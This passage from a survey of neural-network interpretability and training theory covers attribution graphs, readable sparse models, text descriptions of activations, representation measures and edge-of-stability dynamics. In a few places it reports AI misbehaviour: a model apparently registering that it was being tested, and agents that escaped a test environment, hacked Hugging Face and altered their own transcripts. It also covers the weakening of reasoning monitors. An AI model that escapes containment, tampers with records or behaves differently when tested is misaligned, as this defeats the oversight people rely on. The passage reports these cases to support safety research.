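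In one example, the 18-layer model must complete the acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt gives the N. The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to "DAG". In a graph for a similar acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55. The completeness score, which is the share of input to the important nodes that does not come from errors, was 0.87 with light pruning and 0.70 with the default setting.

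Anthropic's researchers have estimated that the method gives them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The failures come partly from the method's design, which holds attention patterns fixed. For example, Haiku chooses "(B) 1945" when given three options for when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature for text following "(b)", but it doesn't show how Haiku identified B as the correct option, because that step depends on attention. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs. In another case, Haiku refused a scrambled request to write malware, but researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its cause because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

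### Testing a reading on 36 + 59

Addition is a good test of feature labels because researchers can run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record which ones activate each feature. The graph for Haiku on 36 + 59 has parallel paths, where some features track the rough size of the sum and others track only its last digit. Together they give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues had at first labelled features from examples of ordinary text, and they mistook one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". It responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59. But of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 1,000 end in 5, and only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 (counting both orders). For 32 + 53, the feature should be active under the mistaken label but not under the correct one.

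The argument that a single weighted sum cannot compute XOR also gives a reason to expect such narrow features. A feature computed in one step that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6, not 5. The network therefore needs intermediate features that recognise particular pairs.

A label also implies how interfering with the feature should change the output. If the network computes size and last digit along separate paths, then suppressing the features for "ends in 6" should change the answer's last digit but not its rough size. When the researchers reversed the sign of those features, Haiku confidently answered 98.

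A further possible explanation for the 8 is that, with the 6 gone, the model adds 9 to itself and gets 18. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92.

| Features suppressed | Answer if separate paths | Answer if remaining digit doubles | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | In the nineties | 98 | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | In the nineties | 92 | 91 |

The doubling explanation fits the first result but not the second, while the separate-paths explanation fits both. The first experiment alone would not have been enough to tell which explanation to trust.

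Ameisen and colleagues also ranked pairs of features by how strongly the graph connects them and, across many interventions, compared this with how much suppressing one feature changed the other in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the local replacement model pointed in roughly the same direction as those in the original (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so the graphs are better guides to nearby effects than to distant ones.

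Matching the original's outputs does not show that a replacement model computes them the same way, just as Ashby's experimenter could not tell from the sealed device's behavior what was inside it. For example, the formulas max(a, b) and a + b − ab give the same result whenever a and b are 0 or 1, but when both are 2, the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. Circuit tracing runs this risk when features for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforce each other over several layers, because a cross-layer transcoder may collapse their interaction into a single early feature. The graph is then easier to read, but it omits something the model may really do.

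### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be easier to read than an ordinary one. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models, trained at OpenAI, in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit therefore has few connections, which limits how much it can mix unrelated things.

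For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models with a similar loss. One circuit closes a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. A unit in an early layer detects that a quotation has opened, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head in a later layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the quotation.

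The researchers tested such circuits by replacing the activation of everything outside them with its average, and the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuits instead, it could not. These results are stronger evidence than a label because they show that the circuits are enough for the task and that the model depends on them.

Sparse models need much more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method explains only the new sparse model, not the dense commercial models that people already use.

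### Turning activations into sentences

Autoencoders and attribution graphs produce output that only trained researchers can interpret (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. After training, the rebuilt activations explained 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

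That objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

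The descriptions often contain false statements, and further training did not reduce the rate. They are more reliable about themes than about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. Researchers can check claims about a passage by comparing them with the text, but they can't check claims about what the model suspects or intends this way.

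*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered that it was being tested. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, and it fell when they made the tests more realistic. It flagged two of 50 real coding conversations, and both were about designing tests.

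A narrower method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model is ready to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the lens, and *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that it averages an activation's effect on later outputs over many contexts. The concepts it finds seem to matter for deliberate reasoning, but according to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, they play no part in most of what the model does. Claude could still converse normally when researchers blocked these concepts, so the lens cannot read most of the processing behind fluent speech and simple recall.

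### What a partial reading is good for

An incomplete reading of a network can still help someone find a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the text descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied in it, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. Because the faulty data independently confirmed the discovery, it would have held even if the descriptions had been wrong about many other things.

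Simon and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability the biology of deep learning. Biology has often been useful while incomplete, since doctors can treat an infection without a full account of the cell. Companies have begun to act on the hope that a partial understanding of networks will also be useful. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the interpretability company Goodfire would help monitor its training runs, though *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) criticises the arrangement as vague.

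Critics can point to cases where reading a network would matter most. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the outside investigators' 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had altered, and could not query the main model involved. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working through long tasks. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is no substitute for reading its features, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that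 several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

The gaps matter more when someone wants to rule out a fault than when they want to find one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain dangerous mechanism, and that a method would detect the mechanism 25% of the time if it were there and never raises a false alarm. A detection would prove that the mechanism is there, but finding nothing would lower its probability only from 50% to about 43%.

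## What it means to measure how much a network represents

It is hard to judge how much of a network researchers have explained without knowing how much it represents. Ten thousand labelled features might be nearly everything that a layer represents, or one feature in a thousand. A measure of expressiveness could in principle give the total, but researchers use "expressiveness" to mean three things: what an architecture could represent with some choice of parameters, what a trained network does represent, and how much of what it represents affects its output.

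What a network could compute, what it represents, and what its output uses differ even for the XOR network. The same architecture could compute whether at least one input is on if it had other parameters. Its current parameters make it represent how many inputs are on and whether both are. Adding a unit that copies the first input but has no connection to the output, as in the discussion of probes, would increase what the network represents but not what its output uses.

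### What an architecture could represent

The best-known result about capacity is the universal approximation theorem. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states it for networks with one hidden layer and any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. For any continuous target function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, a network with enough hidden units can stay within that tolerance of the target everywhere in the region.

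With one input, a person can build such a network by hand from threshold units, which output 0 below a chosen point and 1 above it. A steep enough smooth curve can replace each threshold. Each unit switches on at its own point and adds the target's change since the previous point, so the output is a staircase that follows the target. If the target never changes faster than 5 per unit of input and the tolerance is 0.1, steps of width 0.02 are narrow enough, and about 50 units cover the interval from 0 to 1. With ten inputs, a grid with the same spacing has 50¹⁰ cells, or nearly 10¹⁷. Zhao also describes a theorem by Andrew Barron that avoids the grid for a special class of functions. For these functions, the average squared error of a network with k hidden units can shrink in proportion to 1/k.

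The universal approximation theorem cannot be used to diagnose what a particular network represents. It applies equally to an architecture with random weights and to one that has learned to identify birds, and it does not establish whether training will find the right parameters. Polynomials of unlimited degree are also universal approximators, so the property is not unique to neural networks.

The VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures capacity. It is the largest number of points for which a class of classifiers can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. A single weighted sum of two inputs with a threshold has a VC dimension of 3, because it can produce all eight patterns on the corners of a triangle but cannot produce all sixteen on any four points. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, it cannot give one answer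 to two opposite corners and the other answer to the remaining two, which is the XOR problem again. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, it cannot give that point a different answer from the other three.

The VC dimension depends on more than the number of parameters. A classifier that answers yes whenever sin(ax) is positive has only one parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite, because some large value of a can match any pattern of labels on suitably placed points. The VC dimension also doesn't change as a network learns. Large image classifiers can fit randomly assigned labels, which shows how much they can store but not what a normally trained one has stored.

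For ReLU networks, researchers can also count the straight pieces in the graph of the function the network computes. In the earlier folding example, t(x) = 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½), each further layer of two ReLUs doubles this count, so ten layers make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. The count doubles because t(x) passes through the values between 0 and 1 twice, once rising and once falling, and the next layer turns each pass into a full rise and fall. The argument comes from Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016).

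In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, each ReLU bends the graph at no more than one point. So m units make at most m + 1 straight pieces, and 1,024 pieces take at least 1,023 units.

| Layers of two ReLUs | Straight pieces | Fewest ReLUs in a single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

The ten-layer network has 61 parameters (weights and biases), and the single-layer one has at least 3,070. The general reason, given in Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), is that adding two sawtooth functions with k and l pieces produces a function with at most k + l pieces, while feeding one into the other can produce one with k × l. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), shallow networks cannot even approximate Telgarsky's functions without exponentially many units.

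The size of this advantage depends on how one measures the resources a network uses. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm, which reflects the size of the weights rather than the number of units. The ten-layer sawtooth has slopes of 1,024, and the norm needed for the sawtooth grows exponentially with the number of folds at any depth, so by this measure depth brings little or no benefit.

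A network can also leave some of its architecture's capacity unused. Suppose the weights 2 and −4 are halved in every layer of the sawtooth network. The first layer's output then never exceeds ½, where the next layer bends, so every later layer passes its input on unchanged. The network still has ten layers and 20 ReLUs, but its graph has only two pieces.

Capacity results are still useful because they can rule things out. For example, no amount of training will teach XOR to a network without hidden units. But in Simon and colleagues' account of the field's history, theorists have largely moved on from studying what networks could do to describing what trained networks do.

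### What one trained network represents

Ren and colleagues proposed measuring a network's transformation complexity, which is the entropy of its ReLUs' on-off patterns. This measure does distinguish the two versions of the sawtooth network. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the original has 1,024 equally likely patterns and scores 10 bits, while the version with halved weights has two patterns and scores 1 bit.

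Real networks have too many possible patterns to list, so Ren and colleagues estimate the entropy from a sample of inputs. In ordinary layered networks, the complexity usually fell early in training and rose later. Ren and colleagues think these networks first lose random activity and then learn useful distinctions. In most residual networks, where each layer adds to a running total, the complexity rose from the start and then levelled off.

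They also tested whether a harder task makes a network represent more. They built random networks with up to 31 ReLU layers and trained other networks, with 6 to 24 layers, to imitate them. The deeper imitators had higher complexity when the target was simple, but the shallower ones usually did when it was complicated. Among residual networks, the deeper imitators always had higher complexity, but even theirs began to fall once the task became hard enough. A network's capacity is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it represents after training.

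Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, usually had lower complexity. In one small image classifier, this training cut the second layer's complexity score from 7.417 to 1.216 but barely changed the third layer's (10.966 to 10.949).

For a given rate of activity, complexity falls as units become more dependent on one another. Ren and colleagues point out that this can happen because a network has failed to extract meaningful patterns, or because it has found a few reliable ones and several units repeat them. High scores are as ambiguous as low ones, since the sawtooth network scores 10 bits although one short formula describes it completely.

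Ma and colleagues measure how much of the input a layer has discarded. They add random noise to each pixel and make the noise as large as they can while keeping the average change in the layer's activations within a fixed limit. If the noise on a pixel can be large, the layer has kept little information about that pixel. The pixel's score is the logarithm of the noise's standard deviation, plus a constant.

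Suppose a layer has one unit with activation 3x₁ + x₂, and the variance of its activation is limited to 0.18. The largest noise by this standard has standard deviations of 0.1 on x₁ and 0.3 on x₂, since 9 × 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.18 and each input contributes half of the allowed variance. The layer has discarded about 1.6 (log₂ 3) more bits of information about x₂ than about x₁.

Ma and colleagues call this strict information discarding, and they compare it with reconstruction uncertainty, which they measure by training a decoder to rebuild the picture from the layer. The two measures can give different results. A layer that outputs only the sum of all the pixels uses every pixel, but no decoder could recover any of them. A layer may also discard a pixel that a decoder can estimate from its neighbours.

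Ma and colleagues applied both measures to nine image networks and found that deeper ones usually discarded more information. Networks they damaged by inserting a badly designed block of layers usually discarded more than the originals. They also divided one layer's weights by four and multiplied the next layer's by four, which leaves the output unchanged. Their scores stayed the same, as they should, but the magnitudes of several kinds of heat map changed.

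A bird classifier should ignore the background, so discarding more is not necessarily worse. Ma and colleagues therefore also subtract the average amount discarded inside the bird's outline from the average amount discarded outside it. A person has to mark where the bird is, so this calculation no longer measures the network alone.

### Comparing two networks

Liang and colleagues look for what two networks trained for the same task have in common. They take the activations of one layer from each, x_A and x_B, and train a third network, g, to rebuild x_B from x_A. The third network has branches with different numbers of nonlinear steps, and its loss discourages the complicated ones:

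loss = ‖g(x_A) − x_B‖² + λ(p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here pₖ controls the strength of the branch with k nonlinear steps. The strictest kind of shared knowledge is what the branch with no nonlinear steps can rebuild. Reordering the units or rotating the axes does not affect this match. Liang and colleagues treat the part of x_B that g cannot rebuild as knowledge that A lacks.

They used the method to diagnose AlexNet, which identified 57.0% of birds correctly, by comparing it with ResNet-34, which identified 73.1%. They defined AlexNet's blind spots as the features that only ResNet-34 had. Adding these to the features rebuilt from AlexNet raised accuracy by 16.1%. Removing the AlexNet features that they could not rebuild from ResNet-34, which they considered unreliable, raised accuracy from 60.3% to 65.6%.

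The first result is less impressive than it looks. The parts that g rebuilds and fails to rebuild add up, by definition, to ResNet-34's own features, so the improved classifier was using those features. If 16.1% means percentage points, it is almost exactly the gap between the two networks. The second test has a milder version of this problem because the cleaned features were computed from ResNet-34's activations and may contain some of what ResNet-34 had learned.

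The method also measures how much of a layer changes when researchers train the same architecture twice. The figures below are the share of a layer's variance that researchers cannot reconstruct from the other network's layer.

| Layer | Different starting weights | Different halves of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional | 0.116 | 0.155 |
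| VGG-16, late in the fourth block | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| VGG-16, late in the fifth block | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional | 0.776 | 0.275 |

Liang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks vary more because they overfit when data are scarce. That does not explain the last row, because networks that each saw only half the data should overfit at least as much, but their figure is much lower.

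Many other researchers use a single similarity score. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities among a set of inputs in one network with those in another. Mutual nearest neighbours is a narrower measure, which counts how many of the ten inputs closest to a given one in the first network are also among the ten closest in the second. If one network places a heron, a stork, a sparrow and a finch at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4, each bird has the same nearest neighbour in both, though the distances differ.

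The choice of score matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that greater width or depth alone can raise the scores. The CKA of two unrelated representations is above zero, and it rises with their width relative to the number of inputs. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, it is 10/1,023, or about 1%. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck.

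Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs, so that each picture is matched with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the score is below the threshold

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.40 to 0.14 if the threshold is 0.30, but only to 0.39 if the threshold is 0.01. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

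Whether large networks appear to converge therefore depends on the score used. Gröger and colleagues argue that the scores measure different things, and that the networks come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures relations and distances separately, both among near neighbours and across the whole set of inputs. Neither kind of score shows how much a network represents, because two networks that recorded only the brightness of each photograph would still be perfectly similar.

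### How much of it the output uses

Ren and colleagues also define a second version of their measure, which counts only the part of the complexity that relates to the right answer. In the XOR network, the total complexity is 1.5 bits. One bit of this relates to the answer, which can be determined from which hidden units are on. The other half bit distinguishes the input 00 from 11, which both have the answer 0.

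This version still measures use only statistically. Like a probe, it would assign a full score to a disconnected unit that happened to be on exactly when the answer was 1, so researchers have to change the network to establish what it uses.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measures how much Pythia-1B represents about the task of closing nested brackets in the right order. Pythia-1B is an open language model with saved copies from 154 points in its training. Before any training, a linear probe could explain 86% of the variance in the current depth of nesting, so random weights were enough to make this information available. But for the distance back to the latest unclosed bracket, the share of variance that a probe could explain rose from 3% to 68% during training.

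Ji and colleagues then removed the directions in the relevant layers that recorded which brackets were open. The model's accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the model uses the record of open brackets to close them.

### Counting the directions that training pins down

The measures so far start from activations or outputs. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the parameters and measures how tightly the data constrain them. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual trained networks. Consider all the parameter settings near the trained ones whose loss is within a small amount ε of the trained network's. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this set shrinks too:

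V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ, the local learning coefficient, matters more than the constants c and m. It has simple values for simple losses with parameters u and v and a minimum at zero.

| Extra loss near the minimum | What happens to the volume when ε falls to a hundredth | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Falls to 1/100 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | Falls to 1/10 | ½ |
| u⁴ (one parameter) | Falls to about 1/3 | ¼ |

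In the second row, raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the two parameters count as one. Real networks have many such free directions, such as scaling a ReLU's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor. If the data determined all d parameters of a network, λ would be d/2, and every free direction lowers it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a small λ as a sign of low effective complexity and reports that λ can differ between models with similar training losses.

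Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly. Researchers instead draw random parameter settings, favouring those with a low loss that lie close to the trained ones, and compute

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the drawn settings − loss of the trained network)

where n is the number of data points and β sets how strongly the draws favour a low loss. In a simple bowl-shaped valley, each pinned-down direction adds ½. With ten such directions and nβ = 1,000, the drawn settings have an average extra loss of 0.005, and the estimate is 5.

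Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared these estimates with how far they could compress Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss rose by 0.5. A model with a low λ should tolerate coarser rounding, because more of its parameter settings are nearly as good. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is encouraging, but both quantities rose during training, and two unrelated quantities that rise steadily would also fit a straight line fairly well.

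Ji and colleagues found a more serious problem with the estimates. In Pythia-1B, the standard way of drawing settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the drawn settings were no longer meaningfully close to the trained model. When the researchers tightened the method enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the distribution they had assumed at the start.

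They therefore restricted the draws to settings that keep the predictions nearly the same, and changed one of the model's 144 components at a time. Ranking the components by estimated λ then gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the damage done by switching each one off, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but for brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume that needs only a few samples, whereas the usual estimates of λ take many passes over the data to converge.

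### Checking a measure without a known answer

Nobody has an agreed reference point for how much a large network represents, as freezing water is for a thermometer. Most of these researchers acknowledge the difficulty in some form. Gröger and colleagues write that similarity "has no ground-truth scale". Urdshals and colleagues do not know the true λ of any large transformer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes a formula that, for one relatively simple class of models, can give values far from the known ones at some points, and it offers only upper limits for networks with three layers. Liang and colleagues had to assume that the stronger of two networks had the ideal features.

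Researchers can test a measure on cases where they know part of the answer. Gröger and colleagues used random representations that had nothing in common, and Ma and colleagues used a change to the weights that could not matter. Such tests can expose a bad measure, but passing them does not show that a measure is accurate for a large network. Ji and colleagues came closer to showing this with the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, which they had identified by intervention before they compared it with λ, but their test covers one model and one artificial task.

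The lack of a reference point matters most when two measures disagree, which can easily happen because they measure different things. Transformation complexity counts switching patterns, information discarding measures tolerated noise, and λ counts constrained directions. No formula converts one into another, so a researcher who reports that one network represents more than another has to name the measure.

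Some of the measures have hardly been tried on large language models. Ren, Ma and Liang, each with colleagues, experimented on image networks, although Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 method that measures information discarding word by word in language networks. Transformation complexity would need a new definition, because the units in most current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and so have no clear on and off states. Similarity scores are easier to apply to language models, and Gröger and colleagues computed them for the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Researchers have estimated the local learning coefficient for the Pythia models and, according to Ji and colleagues, for a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores another model's answers).

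## Why the speed and course of training are hard to predict

Measures of how much a network represents describe it at one moment. Engineers also need to know whether training will converge, meaning that the loss stops falling appreciably, and how many steps it will take to get close to that point. They can calculate the number of steps in advance for simple losses, but they usually have to train a deep network to find out.

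### Losses shaped like a bowl

The calculation works for a single parameter w whose loss is a bowl with its lowest point at w*:

loss = ½a(w − w*)²

The curvature a is how quickly the slope steepens away from the lowest point. If the error is w − w* and the learning rate, or step size, is η, gradient descent follows a simple rule:

new error = (1 − ηa) × old error

The faulty weight in the XOR network followed this rule with a = 0.5 and η = 0.5, so each step removed a quarter of the remaining error. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

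| Curvature a | Multiplier 1 − ηa | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves at every step |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | Halves in about 693 steps |
| 20 | −1 | Changes sign at every step but stays the same size |
| 21 | −1.1 | Changes sign and grows by 10% at every step |

Above a curvature of 2/η, here 20, each step overshoots the lowest point by more than the last, and training diverges.

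With several parameters, the steepest direction limits the step size, so the shallowest direction determines how long training takes. If a valley has a curvature of 5 across it and 0.01 along it, the step size must stay below 2/5 = 0.4. Even at that limit, the error along the valley takes about 173 steps to halve.

Classical guarantees extend this reasoning to every convex loss, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. If the curvature never exceeds β, gradient descent with step size 1/β comes within βd²/(2T) of the lowest loss after T steps, where d is the starting distance from the best parameters. With β = 5 and d = 1, the loss is within 0.025 of its lowest value after 100 steps.

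The loss of a network with hidden units is not convex, as the XOR network shows. Swapping its two hidden units, along with their weights and biases, gives a second list of nine numbers that computes the same function, so both lists have a loss of zero. If the loss were convex, it would be zero halfway between them. But the halfway network has two identical hidden units, each with a bias of −½ and an output weight of −½. It gets three of the four inputs wrong by 1.5 each, so its average squared error is about 1.69. The curvature of a network's loss also changes as the weights move, so nobody can determine a suitable β from the network at the start.

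### What theory can calculate for very wide networks

Theorists can recover the simple rule by making a network extremely wide. For any two training photographs, A and B, they can calculate how fast the network's output on each photograph changes as each parameter changes. They then multiply the two rates for each parameter and add up the products. The sum measures how much a training step on A changes the output on B. The matrix of these sums for all pairs of examples is the neural tangent kernel, K.

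If K stays fixed during training and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, then

new errors = old errors − ηK × old errors

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K multiplies by a single number, called its eigenvalue. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηκ, as in the bowl.

For example, suppose the matrix entry is 1 for each of two similar photographs with itself and 0.9 for the two with each other. The eigenvalues are 1.9, for errors that the photographs share, and 0.1, for errors with opposite signs. Before training begins, a person can use these eigenvalues to calculate how quickly each kind of error will shrink. With a step size of 0.1, a shared error halves in about three steps. If one photograph shows a heron and the other a stork, and the network must give them opposite answers, the error with opposite signs takes about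 69 steps to halve.

The kernel stays nearly fixed in a wide network because no single weight has to move far. Suppose the output is a sum of 10,000 activations, each 1 or −1, multiplied by output weights of about size 1 and divided by 100, the square root of the width. Moving each weight by only 0.01 in the right direction raises the output by 1. The hidden layers also change very little, and not at all in the limit of infinite width. Theorists call such training "lazy", as Simon and colleagues explain. They can also use the same kernel to predict error on new data.

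Lazy training leaves out feature learning. Researchers define feature learning differently, but they agree that it requires the hidden activations for a given input to change during training. In the lazy limit, the network keeps the random features it started with and learns only how to combine them. Simon and colleagues add that this omission often leads theorists to overestimate how much data a network needs. Zhao warns that a theorem about lazy training may explain convergence at large width without explaining how features form.

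A different scaling keeps feature learning in the infinite limit. If the sum in the example is divided by 10,000 instead of 100, each output weight has to move by 1, as much as its own size. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. Multiplying the larger network's output by 0.1 made its weights grow and cluster around the three directions used by the smaller network. When the multiplier was 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved.

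Training that changes features is harder to calculate, and theorists can solve it only in special cases. One is the deep linear network, which has no ReLUs. The simplest example multiplies its input by two weights, u and v. If training starts with u = v and takes very small steps, the product s = uv approaches its target s* at the rate 2s(s* − s). Because the rate depends on s, a network that starts near zero learns slowly at first and then suddenly speeds up. If s starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to a target of 4 at time 1.04, but halfway to a target of 1 only at time 3.45. At time 1.04, the network with the smaller target has reached less than 1% of it. Simon and colleagues report a similar tendency in ordinary networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

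The lazy theory may still be useful for fine-tuning, the further training of a language model that has already learned a great deal. According to Simon and colleagues, recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning is nearly lazy.

### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks of ordinary width with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. They tracked the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, and found that it typically does not stay below 2/η, where η is the step size.

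The sharpness nearly always rose to about 2 divided by the step size and stayed there. In one run with a step size of 0.01, it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The loss then resumed its fall, with many short rises along the way, whereas on a bowl-shaped loss the swings would have kept growing. In another run, the sharpness started rising again after the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300, and it stopped near 300.

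Engineers could avoid this regime only by training very slowly. For one standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the researchers approximated infinitely small steps. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished in 329 steps. Guarantees that assume the loss falls at every step, or that the sharpness stays below 2/η, therefore do not apply at any practical training speed.

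Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the swings do not grow forever. When the weights swing from side to side across a valley, the average gradient differs from the gradient at the valley floor. If L is the loss, S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings, then

average gradient ≈ ∇L + ½σ²∇S

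Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the second term pushes the weights towards places where the valley is less steep. Suppose lowering the loss raises the sharpness by 0.05 per step, and the swings lower the sharpness by 0.05σ² per step. The sharpness then rises when σ² is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. The swings grow when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrink when it is below, so the swings and the sharpness limit each other.

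The exact path is very sensitive to where it starts, and often chaotic when several directions reach the threshold together. The average path is simpler. Cohen, Damian and colleagues assumed that the sharpness stays at 2/η, solved for the σ² that would keep it there, and derived an equation for the average path, which they call the central flow. In their experiments on several kinds of network, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights over long stretches of training, while the path for infinitely small steps drifted away from them once the sharpness reached the threshold.

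Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the central flow informally. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it as a formal limit of gradient descent, under the assumption that the loss forms a sharp valley. The central flow also does not capture some real behaviour. *Edge Flow* (2026) reports that once several directions reach the threshold, the sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η. Its equation, in which the size of the swings can lag behind the sharpness, reproduces part of this excess.

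These results explain the course of training better than its length. Nobody has explained why the sharpness of realistic networks rises. Finding where the central flow leads also requires calculating the loss and its curvature along the whole path, so the equation can't be used to estimate quickly how many steps training will take.

The results also come from full-batch training, which engineers almost never use. When each step uses a small batch of examples, the sharpness does not always settle. Larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower, but no known formula predicts its level from the training settings. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) proposes equations for small-batch training that include the central flow as a limiting case.

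### Scaling laws

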